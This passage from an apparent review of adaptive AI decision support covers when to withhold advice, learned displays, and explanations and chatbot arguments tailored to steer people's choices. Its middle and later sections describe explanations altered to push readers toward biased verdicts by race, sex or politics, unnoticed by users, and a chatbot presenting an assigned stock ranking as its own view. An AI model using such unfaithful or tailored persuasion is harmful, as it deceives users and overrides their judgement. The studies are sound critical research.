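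The training data came from 142 people, who each made 24 decisions with randomly chosen help and answered nine test questions without help. The algorithm went through these records 200 times, and the finished policy takes the action with the highest entry in each state. The 3,408 assisted decisions were spread over 256 combinations of state and action, an average of 13 each. For states where the AI was wrong, the average was under seven.

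Buçinca and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning to simpler methods partly because it can account for how help now affects a person later. But only the learning policy uses it that way. The accuracy policy sets γ to 0, which leaves out later effects, so it is in effect a table of which kind of help went with the most correct answers in each state.

### Results for accuracy and for learning

Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies on new participants, 316 in the first experiment and 964 in the second. The second experiment added a policy that weighted accuracy and learning equally, and two more comparisons, one with only explanations and one with help chosen at random. The table gives the share of assisted decisions that people got right, by need for cognition.

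| Help | First experiment, high | First experiment, low | Second experiment, high | Second experiment, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| Combined policy | – | – | 72% | 73% |
| Learning policy | 66% | 68% | 67% | 68% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 67% | 65% | 69% | 67% |
| Explanation only | – | – | 69% | 70% |
| Random help | – | – | 68% | 68% |
| AI alone | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

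The accuracy policy beat every fixed or random design, both for people high in need for cognition and for people low in it. It beat recommendation with explanation by 5 to 10 points. It also produced complementarity, with people and the AI together doing significantly better than the AI alone among those high in need for cognition in the first experiment and those low in it in the second.

The results for learning were much weaker. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition scored 66% on later unaided questions if they had used the learning policy, 56% if they had used the accuracy policy, and 64% if they had used the usual design, which gave a recommendation with an explanation every time. The learning policy therefore had no clear advantage over the usual design. People high in need for cognition scored between 61% and 63% under all three. In the second experiment, the learning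 policy did no better than any other.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons. The second experiment had 15 assisted questions, compared with 21 in the first, so participants had less time to learn. Researchers also know of few kinds of help that reliably teach people, so the algorithm had few to choose from. In the second experiment, participants high in need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy and combined policies than with most of the others, but their test scores did not differ reliably.

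Explanations without a recommendation had a mixed effect on people low in need for cognition. In the second experiment, those who saw only explanations scored 66% on later questions, against 58% for those who also saw recommendations. But they went along with the AI on 76% of the questions it got wrong, against 59% for the other group. They seem to have thought about a misleading reason and found it convincing, although researchers had generally assumed that help that makes people think also makes them rely less on the AI. The explanations also described one of the exercises favorably, so some participants may have taken them as recommendations.

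### What the system knew about the AI's mistakes

The main weakness of these experiments is the input called "AI uncertainty". Buçinca and colleagues told the system whether the AI was right on each question, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A deployed system would have to estimate how likely the AI is to be wrong. A summary by Harvard's engineering school says only that the system accounts for how confident the AI model is. The system also knew which concept decided each case and whether the person's earlier answers had been correct, whereas in practice it may take weeks to find out whether a doctor's diagnosis was right.

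When there are only two options, anyone who knows when the AI is wrong could get every question right by reversing its mistakes. So when people with the accuracy policy beat the AI, they had help from a system that had more information than the AI did.

When the AI was right, the policy usually showed a recommendation with an explanation, and sometimes the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, the policy showed nothing to people high in need for cognition, and either nothing or the button to people low in it. In the training data, people low in need for cognition had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering them the button was close to showing them nothing.

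A rough calculation suggests that withholding wrong advice accounts for most of the gain. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong on 6 of 21 questions, and people who saw a recommendation with an explanation got 63% of those wrong. People high in need for cognition got about 41% wrong when working unaided. Giving them no advice on those six questions would therefore have raised their overall accuracy from 67% to about 73%, compared with the 75% the policy reached.

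The evidence for adapting the policy to the person is weaker. To test whether need for cognition mattered, Buçinca and colleagues shuffled the "high" and "low" labels among participants 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. For accuracy policies, the real labels produced a bigger difference between the two groups than most of the shuffled labels did, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). For learning policies the difference was clear (p = 0.002), but those policies had little effect on what people learned. Adapting to current knowledge and initial skill might still have helped, but we can't tell how much because the experiments included no policy that adapted only to the case.

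### Predicting when advice will help

An earlier experiment shows how much of the benefit remains when a system has to predict the AI's mistakes. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 online workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Each worker judged 50 real cases with known outcomes and gave a first estimate before seeing any advice.

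Noti and Chen had good reason to withhold some advice. In data from an earlier study, people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases. They were more accurate in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those, seeing the algorithm's estimate made people's answers worse.

Noti and Chen trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to decide when to give advice. They trained it on 6,250 predictions by 250 earlier participants. The model uses the defendant's description, the algorithm's risk estimate and the person's first estimate to predict whether the algorithm's estimate is closer to the truth than the person's. If it predicts that it is, the person sees the algorithm's estimate and can revise their own. The model made the right choice 74% of the time and gave advice in 37% of cases.

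The experiment also had a group whose system was always told which estimate was closer, just as Buçinca and colleagues' system was told whether the AI was right. Noti and Chen scored the final estimates in two ways. If someone puts the risk at 30% and the defendant complies, the error is 0.3. The linear score is one minus the error, or 0.70 here. The quadratic score is one minus the squared error, or 0.91, and it penalises large errors more heavily relative to small ones.

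| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| When the trained model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Whenever it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.653 |

The trained model did better than constant advice on both scores. It achieved about a fifth of the improvement that perfect knowledge would have brought on the quadratic score, and about three-fifths on the linear score. The pair did roughly as well as the algorithm alone, better on the linear score and worse on the quadratic. Buçinca and colleagues' system would probably also lose some of its advantage if it used a realistic estimate of uncertainty, but the tasks are too different to say how much.

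Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", people with the trained model gave that label to 23% of the defendants who complied with their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against the risk of releasing someone who will offend or fail to appear.

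Noti and Chen found that people respond more strongly to rarer advice, which they call the scarcity effect. In the group that got advice at random, those who happened to get less of it were more likely to adopt each estimate (a correlation of −0.23). When the algorithm's estimate differed from theirs, people adopted that exact estimate 74% of the time with the trained model, 68% with random advice, and 31% with constant advice. The high figure for random advice suggests that good timing was not the main reason for the gap, although Noti and Chen caution that rarity may not explain all of it.

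Responding more strongly to advice helps only if the advice is right. Swaroop and colleagues report a scarcity effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). Among people who were not under time pressure, those who got a mixture of kinds of help relied more on wrong recommendations than those who saw a recommendation every time. A system that withholds most bad advice may therefore make the bad advice it still shows more harmful.

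Giving advice less often may also protect judgements that people make better than the algorithm. Participants working without advice estimated the risk as zero in 10.5% of cases, and those estimates were more accurate than their estimates were on average. The algorithm never gave zero. People who saw its estimate every time almost stopped giving zero as a first estimate, while those with the trained model still gave zero in 11% of cases.

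This system adapts to a person's first estimate for the current case, but uses no other information about them. Two people who give the same first estimate for the same defendant get the same treatment, even if one is usually right and the other usually wrong. Noti and Chen suggest adding people's past behaviour or confidence as a next step.

### Learning about one person from nothing

A new user has no past behaviour to learn from. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a system called Modiste that starts with no information about the person and learns as they work. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses an option based on the details of each case and gets feedback only on the option it chose.

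For each question, Modiste estimates how likely the person is to make a mistake with each kind of help. One version bases this estimate on the most similar questions the person has already answered. If they got three of five similar questions wrong with a language model's suggestion and one of five wrong alone, the estimated error rates are 60% and 20%, so Modiste would normally hide the suggestion. It also makes an allowance for options it has rarely tried, because a few unlucky answers could otherwise permanently rule out a useful kind of help.

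Bhatt and colleagues compared Modiste with a population-wide policy, which varies help by question but not by person. They made this policy by taking a majority vote among policies learned for ten earlier participants. The Buçinca experiments did not include this comparison.

The researchers first simulated users, based on the measured strengths and weaknesses of 20 real people. For some simulated users, the best kind of help varied from topic to topic. On a set of school and university questions, compared with the best possible policy for them, these users' error rate was 12 percentage points higher with the population-wide policy and 5 points higher with the best version of Modiste. Users who did equally well with any kind of help gained nothing from personalisation.

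Eighty people then used the real system. Thirty identified animals in 100 blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures, either alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a summary of other people's answers. The best version of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors than every alternative, including the population-wide policy. The other 50 answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without a language model's answer. They did better with Modiste than alone, but no better than when they were always shown the model's answer, because most people did better with that answer on nearly everything.

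The picture task is weaker evidence for personalisation than it looks, because Bhatt and colleagues built it so that the best help depended on the animal. They left the AI's pictures uncorrupted for deer and cats, and the summary of people's answers uncorrupted for horses and frogs. Nearly everyone should therefore have needed the AI for deer and the summary for frogs. A good rule based only on the picture might have done as well as Modiste, and the population-wide policy may have done worse because ten people's records were too few to find that rule. Each group also had only five people.

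The question task was closer to ordinary use, and people came to it with different knowledge. Modiste learned different policies for different people. It often withheld the language model's mathematics answers from people who were good at mathematics, a subject where the model was weak. But average accuracy was no higher than with the simplest fixed design. The language model was also much weaker than current ones, and with a stronger model, people would do better alone on fewer topics.

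Because Modiste learns from scratch, some people get help that doesn't suit them while it tries out the options, and the reported results cover only the last ten questions. Modiste also requires immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, which is possible in training exercises but seldom in lending or medicine.

### Adapting to measured over-reliance

A quicker approach is to measure one thing about the person that is likely to matter. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance with probe questions, which paired a question with a wrong recommendation to see whether the person would accept it.

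Participants played a doctor treating aliens during a 20-minute shift. Each patient was a logic puzzle, and the player used the alien's symptoms and a list of rules to find the right medicine. The system could show no advice, show a recommendation and explanation immediately, or show both only after the player had given an initial answer. Delaying advice in this way is one of several methods of making people think first.

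In a first experiment with 147 people, two probe questions were enough to sort participants into over-reliers and others with 92% accuracy. Adding response times, general reliance on the AI or personality scores did not improve the prediction. Over-reliers had lower need for cognition in this experiment, but only marginally so in a second one with 526 people, and results for other personality traits were also inconsistent between the two. These findings fit Huber's doubts about building systems around personality tests, and suggest that watching how someone behaves on the task works better. Probe questions give deliberately wrong advice, which could do harm in real work, so a hospital or bank would have to confine them to practice cases.

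In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues used two policies they designed from earlier data. The policy for over-reliers gives a recommendation at once when the AI is certain and no advice when it is uncertain. The policy for everyone else always shows advice, because they can check a wrong recommendation and may use it to reach the answer faster. As in the Buçinca experiments, "uncertain" meant that the AI was wrong.

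After the two probe questions, which took about six minutes, participants got either the policy designed for their group or the one designed for the other group. Comparing the two shows how much the match between policy and person matters. The table shows people's scores minus the AI's score, in percentage points.

| Policy | Over-reliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for over-reliers | +3 | +8 |
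| Designed for the others | −3 | +5 |
| Recommendation at once, every time | −3 | +9 |
| Random help | −10 | +9 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the policy designed for them than with any alternative. For the other participants, no policy was reliably better than another. Across all participants, performance with personalisation averaged 4 points above the AI's, the same as with a recommendation shown every time.

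These results give little reason to treat the two groups differently. The policy designed for over-reliers also worked well for everyone else, and giving it to all participants would have produced an average of about 6 points above the AI, rather than 4. That difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that sorting people helped. The policy helped over-reliers by hiding wrong advice, and a system that can identify wrong advice may as well hide it from everyone.

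Choosing help according to the person could be more useful when the system can only estimate whether its recommendations are right. Hiding every recommendation that might be wrong would also hide many that are right. That may be worthwhile for someone who accepts nearly every recommendation, but not for someone who checks them. None of these experiments combined a realistic estimate of the AI's uncertainty with a comparison between policies matched and mismatched to the person, and testing this idea would require both.

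Systems can also adapt help to how much a person currently trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) studied laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, and found that a person's trust at the start of an interaction strongly predicted whether they would rely on the AI. Adapting the help to that trust reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. The AI was simulated, but the study is one of the few in this area to include professionals.

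Measurements like these can go out of date because the help changes people's behaviour. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, everyone spent ten minutes with random help before getting a policy, and participants who were not over-reliers learned to check the AI's answers. Afterwards they accepted only 22% of its wrong recommendations. In the second experiment, the policy started after two probe questions. Among participants who were not over-reliers, those who got the policy designed for them accepted 41% of wrong recommendations, compared with 18% for those who kept getting random help. Some had learned to check, but others followed the AI or ignored it. The system had classed them as people who could safely see wrong advice, and then gave them less practice in spotting it. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a system should track the help each person has seen and consider later decisions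 when choosing the next kind.

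## Redesigning displays and explanations with a model of the reader

Modiste and similar systems choose from a few forms of help that a designer prepared in advance. With a behaviour model, a designer can search for a new display. Researchers first show people many cases with varied displays, record what they decide, and fit the behaviour model to these records. When a new case arrives, a program tests displays on the model and shows the person the one with the highest predicted chance of producing the decision the designer wants. Vodrahalli and colleagues used this procedure to adjust a single confidence score, and other researchers have applied it to charts, faces and written explanations.

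The procedure works for any target decision, so a designer can use it to steer readers toward a good estimate of the right answer or toward a different outcome that the designer prefers.

### Learning a display from people's answers

Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, trained a neural network to turn each case into a picture that leads people to the right decision. The network converts the case into a short list of numbers, and a fixed program draws the picture from them. To improve the picture, the training algorithm has to calculate how a small change in the numbers would change the person's answer, which is impossible with a real person. Hilgard and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the proxy, to stand in for the person. They repeated three steps:

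1. Show people the current pictures and record their decisions.
2. Train the proxy to predict those decisions.
3. Adjust the first network until the proxy makes better decisions, then draw new pictures.

The proxy only has to be accurate for pictures close to the current ones, because it is used only to find small changes that would help. But each adjustment produces pictures the proxy has not seen, so the researchers have to keep collecting new responses from people.

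The simplest test used clouds of 40 points in three dimensions. The points form an X or an O when seen from one direction, but look like noise from most others. Twelve computer science students classified flat views of these clouds in five rounds of 15, and the algorithm adjusted the viewing angle between rounds. Accuracy rose from 68% to 91%. The students never saw a recommendation or learned whether they were right, so most of the gain probably came from the better view, though practice may have helped. In a typical run, the first view contained enough information for a machine to classify every cloud, but people could not make sense of it.

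The second test used real loans from Lending Club. Online workers saw an applicant's data beside a computer-generated face, which they knew represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant. The network controlled the face's appearance, including how happy, trustworthy or old it looked, and learned from about 6,000 decisions which faces led to good choices. After six rounds, people who saw the face were right 69% of the time, compared with 57.5% for people who saw only the data. People who saw the algorithm's predicted probability did about as well as those who saw the face, and the algorithm by itself was right 73% of the time.

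The face therefore had no advantage in accuracy over a plain number. Hilgard and colleagues were more interested in whether people would use the face differently, and 83% of those shown it said they relied on the applicant's data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those shown the number. The face also conveyed more than a yes or no. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped faces among applicants for whom the proxy predicted the same decision.

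Keeping people's attention on the case is most useful when they have information the machine lacks. Hilgard and colleagues explored this by simulating doctors who judge emergency patients. A patient's true risk is the sum of one point for diabetes, one for heart disease, and up to three for how long they waited before coming in. Only the doctor has the waiting time. Race and income are partly correlated with it, so an ordinary linear model uses them as substitutes. A doctor who then adds the waiting time to the model's score counts part of its effect twice, as in Amin and colleagues' X-ray example.

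| How the simulated doctor uses waiting time | Accuracy with ordinary model | Accuracy with model trained on a proxy of the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds it | 67% | 100% |
| Adds it less often when the model gives race or income more weight | 89% | 100% |
| The same, but distinguishes only long and short waits | 89% | 95% |
| Never uses it | 89% | 89% |

For the doctor in the second row, the training procedure produced a model that used only diabetes and heart disease. This model would predict worse by itself, but it lets the doctor contribute their own knowledge. The doctors and their habits were invented, so the simulation shows only that the method can find a model that complements what a doctor knows if the proxy describes the doctor well.

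### Altering explanations to produce a chosen decision

A common kind of AI explanation gives each fact about a case a score for how strongly it pushed the AI towards one answer or the other. LIME and SHAP are two standard ways to calculate these scores. Li and Yin investigated whether someone with no access to the AI could replace the scores with others that lead people to a chosen decision.

The researchers first had 272 people each decide 15 cases with an AI recommendation and an explanation. Some participants saw LIME or SHAP scores, and others saw versions with some scores randomly hidden or enlarged, which gave the behaviour model a wider range of explanations to learn from. The model is a small neural network with four inputs: the facts of the case, the AI's recommendation, the explanation scores, and each fact multiplied by its score. The products represent how a high score draws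 attention to a fact.

Write x for the facts, m for the recommendation (+1 or −1) and e for the list of scores. For each case, a program searches for the e that maximises

P(target decision | x, m, e), provided that the scores in e add up to a number with the same sign as m.

The program starts with random scores between −1 and 1. It then calculates which small changes would most increase the predicted probability and makes them, repeating this step up to 100 times. It runs the whole search five times and averages the results.

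The condition on the sum is meant to ensure that the altered explanation still supports the AI's recommendation, but very different scores can meet it. Suppose the AI predicts that someone earns more than $50,000, and the ordinary scores are +0.4 for occupation, +0.3 for education and −0.1 for age. A search for scores that make people doubt the prediction might arrive at +0.2, +0.2 and −0.35. The total is still positive, so the explanation counts as supporting the prediction, but age now looks like the most important fact, and it counts against the prediction. The search also treats the condition as a penalty with a small weight, so some altered explanations may not meet it.

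Li and Yin tested altered explanations on four tasks with 1,189 participants, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation. In the benign version, the target was Li and Yin's best estimate of the right answer, which combined the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what people would decide unaided. In the adversarial version, the target depended on group membership. The program steered people towards judging that men earn more than $50,000 and women less, that Black defendants will reoffend and white defendants will not, that text with a Democratic leaning is biased and text with a Republican leaning is not, and that text attacking white people is toxic and text attacking Black people is not.

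| Task | Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the behaviour model | Effect of benign version on accuracy | Effect of adversarial version on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | 74% | Better | Worse by sex |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 79% | Better | Worse by race |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 65% | Better | Worse by political leaning |
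| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 76% | No clear change | Possibly worse by race (p < 0.1) |

Fairness here means that people make each kind of mistake equally often for both groups. In the income task, for example, the researchers compared how often participants wrongly judged low-earning men and low-earning women to be high earners. They used two such measures, and in each task only one showed evidence of harm. Everyone doing the same task saw the same AI recommendations, so the extra unfairness came from the explanations.

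Participants in the toxicity task were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary explanations, so there was little room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzes two older experiments, and the results fit this interpretation. Explanations helped people detect deceptive text, which they did badly without help, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations added little to what readers could already tell.

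The behaviour models predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly. A rule that assumed everyone always follows the AI might have done nearly as well, so these figures don't show how much the models had learned about explanations. At this accuracy, a designer can't rely on the models to steer a particular person in a particular case, but the experiments show that even a rough model can shift the decisions of a group. The models adapt an explanation to the case and to an average person, using no information about the individual reader, so two people with the same case see the same altered scores.

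Participants rated altered and ordinary explanations about equally for transparency, usefulness, comprehensibility and trust, in both the benign and the adversarial versions. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. This evidence is indirect, because nobody saw the two kinds of explanation side by side and none of the ratings covered whether an explanation might be false. Still, a company relying on user ratings to detect tampering would probably have missed it.

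### Useful explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the AI reached its answer. The altered explanations are not faithful, even in the benign version. The search that produces them starts from random numbers and never queries the AI, so the scores are connected to the AI only by the condition on their sum.

Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, basing this mainly on his age, but the altered explanation stresses the seriousness of the charge. The judge may make a better decision but misunderstand how the AI works. If the AI relied on race, the altered explanation could hide that. Someone who wants to find faults in the AI, or tell the defendant why it classed him as high risk, needs the faithful explanation, even if that explanation leads to worse decisions on average.

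*When AI Persuades* (2026) points out that evaluations of faithfulness compare an explanation with the AI's internal workings and do not measure how it influences people. An explanation could therefore pass such an evaluation and still mislead most of its readers.

One compromise is to show only some of the real scores. *Selective Explanations* (2023) describes a system that chooses which scores to show based on what the recipient considers relevant. In one study, participants either picked the features they thought mattered or criticised the AI's own explanation, and the system used their input to choose. This improved decisions and reduced over-reliance. Leaving out scores can still mislead, but all the scores shown come from the AI.

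A designer can also vary the emphasis of an explanation. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, used a small robot to explain forecasts in a stock-trading game that covered 45 simulated days. The robot raised its voice, swung its arm and lit up its eyes when a behaviour model predicted that this emphasis would bring the player's next trade closer to the one the system favoured. Of 51 players, 16 followed the system closely and earned the most. Another 11 tended to trade against it in the first half of the game and did worst. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest weaker emphasis for such people. Their analysis had no comparison group without the robot, so these players might have traded the same way anyway.

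Hiding the target also has a drawback that these experiments did not measure. In Li and Yin's benign version, the system shows people the AI's recommendation but uses the explanation to move them towards its own estimate, which is generally more accurate. No group in the experiment was shown that estimate, so we don't know whether the altered explanations were better than an honest improvement to the advice. Hiding the estimate also makes it hard to say whether the benign version is manipulation.

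### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, so a system that uses a behaviour model has far more explanations to select from. But fluent reasons do not improve decisions by themselves. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict incomes or students' exam results. Participants saw GPT-4o's predictions alone or with explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change.

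*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of unselective help with help chosen by a behaviour model. Participants predicted incomes or reoffending with advice from a conventional AI. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact might have contributed to the AI's recommendation, for example that ten years of education makes a high income less likely. In a first experiment with 284 people, the analyses made no significant difference, whether shown all at once or one at a time in random order.

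The researchers then used the one-at-a-time data to train a behaviour model that estimates the person's state of mind. The model bases its first estimate on the case and the AI's recommendation, then updates it after each analysis according to whether the person agreed with that analysis. Before each step, the algorithm calculates how much showing each remaining analysis would raise the probability of the target decision, including through its effect on later steps. It shows the best one, or stops if none is likely to help. Unlike Li and Yin's method, this one adapts to the individual, though only through their reactions to the current case. The target decision again combined the AI's recommendation with a prediction of people's unaided judgement.

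In a second experiment with 844 people, those who saw the selected analyses over-relied on the AI less than every other group that received its advice, in both tasks. They were also more accurate than people who saw the analyses in random order or ranked by importance. They did significantly better than people who saw no analyses only in the income task, and significantly better than people who saw all of them only in the reoffending task. They read between two and three analyses per case, while people who saw them in random order read nearly five. The selected analyses still led to higher accuracy in a further experiment where everyone saw about the same number, so the choice of analyses mattered as well as their number.

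The algorithm worked mainly by showing one side of the argument. When the target matched the AI's recommendation, about two-thirds of the selected analyses supported that recommendation. When the target differed, only 11% did in the income task and 15% in the reoffending task. To make people trust a prediction of high income, the algorithm most often selected analyses about the person having a professional job, being male, or working in the private sector. To make them doubt it, the algorithm selected analyses about the person being young, being divorced, or having little education. Each analysis may be reasonable, but a reader who sees three on one side doesn't know that a program chose them for their effect.

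These analyses are not faithful explanations either, because GPT-4 saw only the case and the recommendation and guessed at the reasons. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and call their method a double-edged sword because it could easily be used for a different goal.

A system that selects among finished texts is limited to what a language model has already written. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a language model to write explanations that help people decide correctly. The task was to tell whether a short social media post was written by a person or an AI. The explanations list features to look for in the post and never state a verdict.

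The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1. They were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. A behaviour model trained on their decisions correctly predicted 71.0% of new ones. Given only the post, it predicted 60.8%, so it had captured some of the hints' effect on decisions. Even always predicting the most common response to each combination of post and hint would have been right only about 73% of the time, because people who see the same thing often disagree.

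In the training stage, the language model Qwen 3.6 writes eight sets of hints for each post, and the behaviour model estimates the probability q that a person who reads them will answer correctly. Each set earns a reward of

1 + log q, but never less than −5.

Training makes the model more likely to write hints like those whose reward was above the average of the eight. Because of the logarithm, fixing a misleading hint raises the reward more than improving a good one. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

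Shu and colleagues tested the result on 693 people. The figures are adjusted for differences between people and between posts.

| How the researchers trained the model that wrote the hints | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| To help people decide correctly, using real decisions | 63.7% |
| The same, using decisions by an AI that played the participants | 55.1% |
| To classify posts correctly itself | 54.6% |
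| To write hints that an AI judge prefers | 51.0% |

The second row shows a risk of replacing human participants with simulated ones. An AI playing the participants classified 76.4% of the posts correctly, far more than real people did, so a behaviour model trained on its answers learned which hints help a reader who can already recognise AI writing.

Shu and colleagues criticise Li and Yin's approach for steering people towards an answer without helping them understand the task. Their own hints may do this to some extent, because a model that learns to choose the right words indirectly conveys its answer. For example, one AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint can present this phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. In the original data, people judging AI-written posts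 were right 65.3% of the time when the hint used words associated with AI, and 37.3% when it used words associated with people.

The experiment can't separate this from real help in reading the post, because no group saw a verdict and no group went without hints. The model trained to classify posts was itself right 85.7% of the time, so people who adopted its verdicts would have done much better than 63.7%. The hints have one advantage over altered scores, because readers can check whether the feature is in the post. Researchers would have to test readers later without hints to find out whether they learn anything from checking.

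### Decision aids that state their strategy

A system can also tell people openly how to make a decision. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, used AI to discover a good strategy and put it into plain instructions. Unlike the other methods, theirs starts with a model of the problem rather than of the reader. It treats a decision as a series of look-ups, each of which reveals one number and takes some money or effort. Reinforcement learning finds the order of look-ups that best balances the quality of the final choice against the money or effort spent. Other algorithms summarise this strategy as a logical rule and turn the rule into ordered steps. A dictionary prepared by the researchers then supplies everyday words for the task, such as "hotels" or "interest rates".

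An earlier version of the method produced flowcharts, which people found hard to use. In an experiment with 42 people, those given a flowchart followed the strategy in 69% of their clicks. Those given step-by-step instructions followed it in 85% of their clicks and were a third faster. The researchers wrote these instructions by hand, then built the algorithm to generate similar ones.

They tested the generated instructions on 109 people. In one task, participants chose among three mortgages, each with one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five years and a third for the following 25. They could uncover up to three of the nine rates. The aid was an instruction to "Click the most long-term interest rates that you have not clicked yet", and to stop once they had seen them all or found the lowest possible rate. People with the aid chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7% of the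 time, compared with 46.8% without it. In the other task, planning a road trip with low hotel costs, the aid raised the average score from 237 to 276 points, even though people followed its strategy in only about half of their look-ups.

Becker and colleagues designed the mortgage task so that long-term rates mattered most, and the advice depends on that assumption. A real borrower who expects to sell the house in five years has little use for the rate in year twenty. But the aid shows its strategy, so this borrower can see that it doesn't fit and ignore it, which someone looking at altered explanation scores can't do.

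Even here, people's reactions influenced the wording, because the researchers piloted several versions and kept the one that people followed most. They also can't tell whether participants understood why long-term rates mattered or just followed the instructions, because nobody had to choose a mortgage afterwards without the aid.

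## Tailoring wording and arguments in conversation

A chatbot can adapt every reply to the information it has about a person. Most experiments on this have measured whether people come to agree with the chatbot, and only a few have measured whether they do better as a result.

### The stock-ranking experiment

Rahman and colleagues tested style-based and context-based personalisation separately, while keeping the advice and the evidence the same. Their 240 participants were US adults who had invested in shares before. Each ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them for up to ten minutes with a chatbot that used GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. Throughout, they could see market data for each company and one argument each for and against investing in it.

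The chatbot argued for one of the six possible rankings and presented it as its own judgement, but the researchers had assigned the ranking in advance, rotating through all six as participants arrived. Because the chatbot argued for each ranking equally often, its recommendations as a whole contained no information about which stock was best. Participants' movement towards its ranking therefore shows that it influenced them, not that their rankings improved.

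Every chatbot followed the same six steps. It announced its ranking, defended its first choice, compared the first stock with the second and then the second with the third, restated the ranking in terms of finances, growth and risk, and summed up. It could use only the figures and arguments that participants could also see. It had to remind them that the decision was theirs, and it could not ask them to change their ranking.

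For style-based personalisation, participants answered a 20-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The researchers classed each person as low, medium or high on each trait and instructed the chatbot to adjust its reply length, punctuation, tone and hedging to match. A very extraverted person got a bold, talkative chatbot that used exclamation marks and emojis. Without this form of personalisation, the chatbot used plain statements in a flat tone.

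For context-based personalisation, the chatbot received the person's age group, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, income, household status and values. Every reply had to connect a point about the stocks to at least one concrete fact about the person's life. The chatbot expressed the person's values as everyday priorities, for example "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Sixty participants got both forms of personalisation, 60 got neither, and 60 got each form alone.

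| Outcome | Context absent | Context present | Style absent | Style present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Average shift in likelihood of investing, towards the AI's view | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
| How right they thought the AI's ranking was (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |
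| How influenced they felt (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |

The second row measures how far a person's ranking is from the AI's by adding up how many places each stock is out of position. If the AI ranks three stocks A, B, C and the person ranks them B, A, C, two stocks are each one place out, so the distance is 2. The largest possible distance with three stocks is 4. If the person then switches to A, B, C, they have moved 2 towards the AI.

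Context-based personalisation roughly doubled the odds that people moved further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Style-based personalisation had no detectable effect on this movement. It seemed to make people more likely to change their ranking in some way, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

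Participants who got context-based personalisation felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI detectably better or worse. They rated the quality and rightness of its advice, its intelligence and likeability, two kinds of trust, and whether they would use it again. The data are inconclusive on likeability, but suggest that any difference in the other six ratings was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. As with Li and Yin's altered explanations, user ratings showed little of the effect on decisions.

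The third row of the table makes the main result less secure. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each stock, and the row shows how much more that rating rose for the AI's favourite than for its least favourite. Context-based personalisation made almost no difference to this measure. With 240 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so a moderate effect is still possible, but only the rankings provide evidence that personalisation changed decisions.

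People who started further from the AI's ranking thought its advice was less right, but they did not resist it more. They moved about the same share of the distance towards the AI's ranking as people who started closer. Self-described beginners and intermediate investors changed their rankings more often than advanced ones (52.0% against 38.6%), though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests either. There was no reliable evidence that personalisation affected beginners and intermediate investors more.

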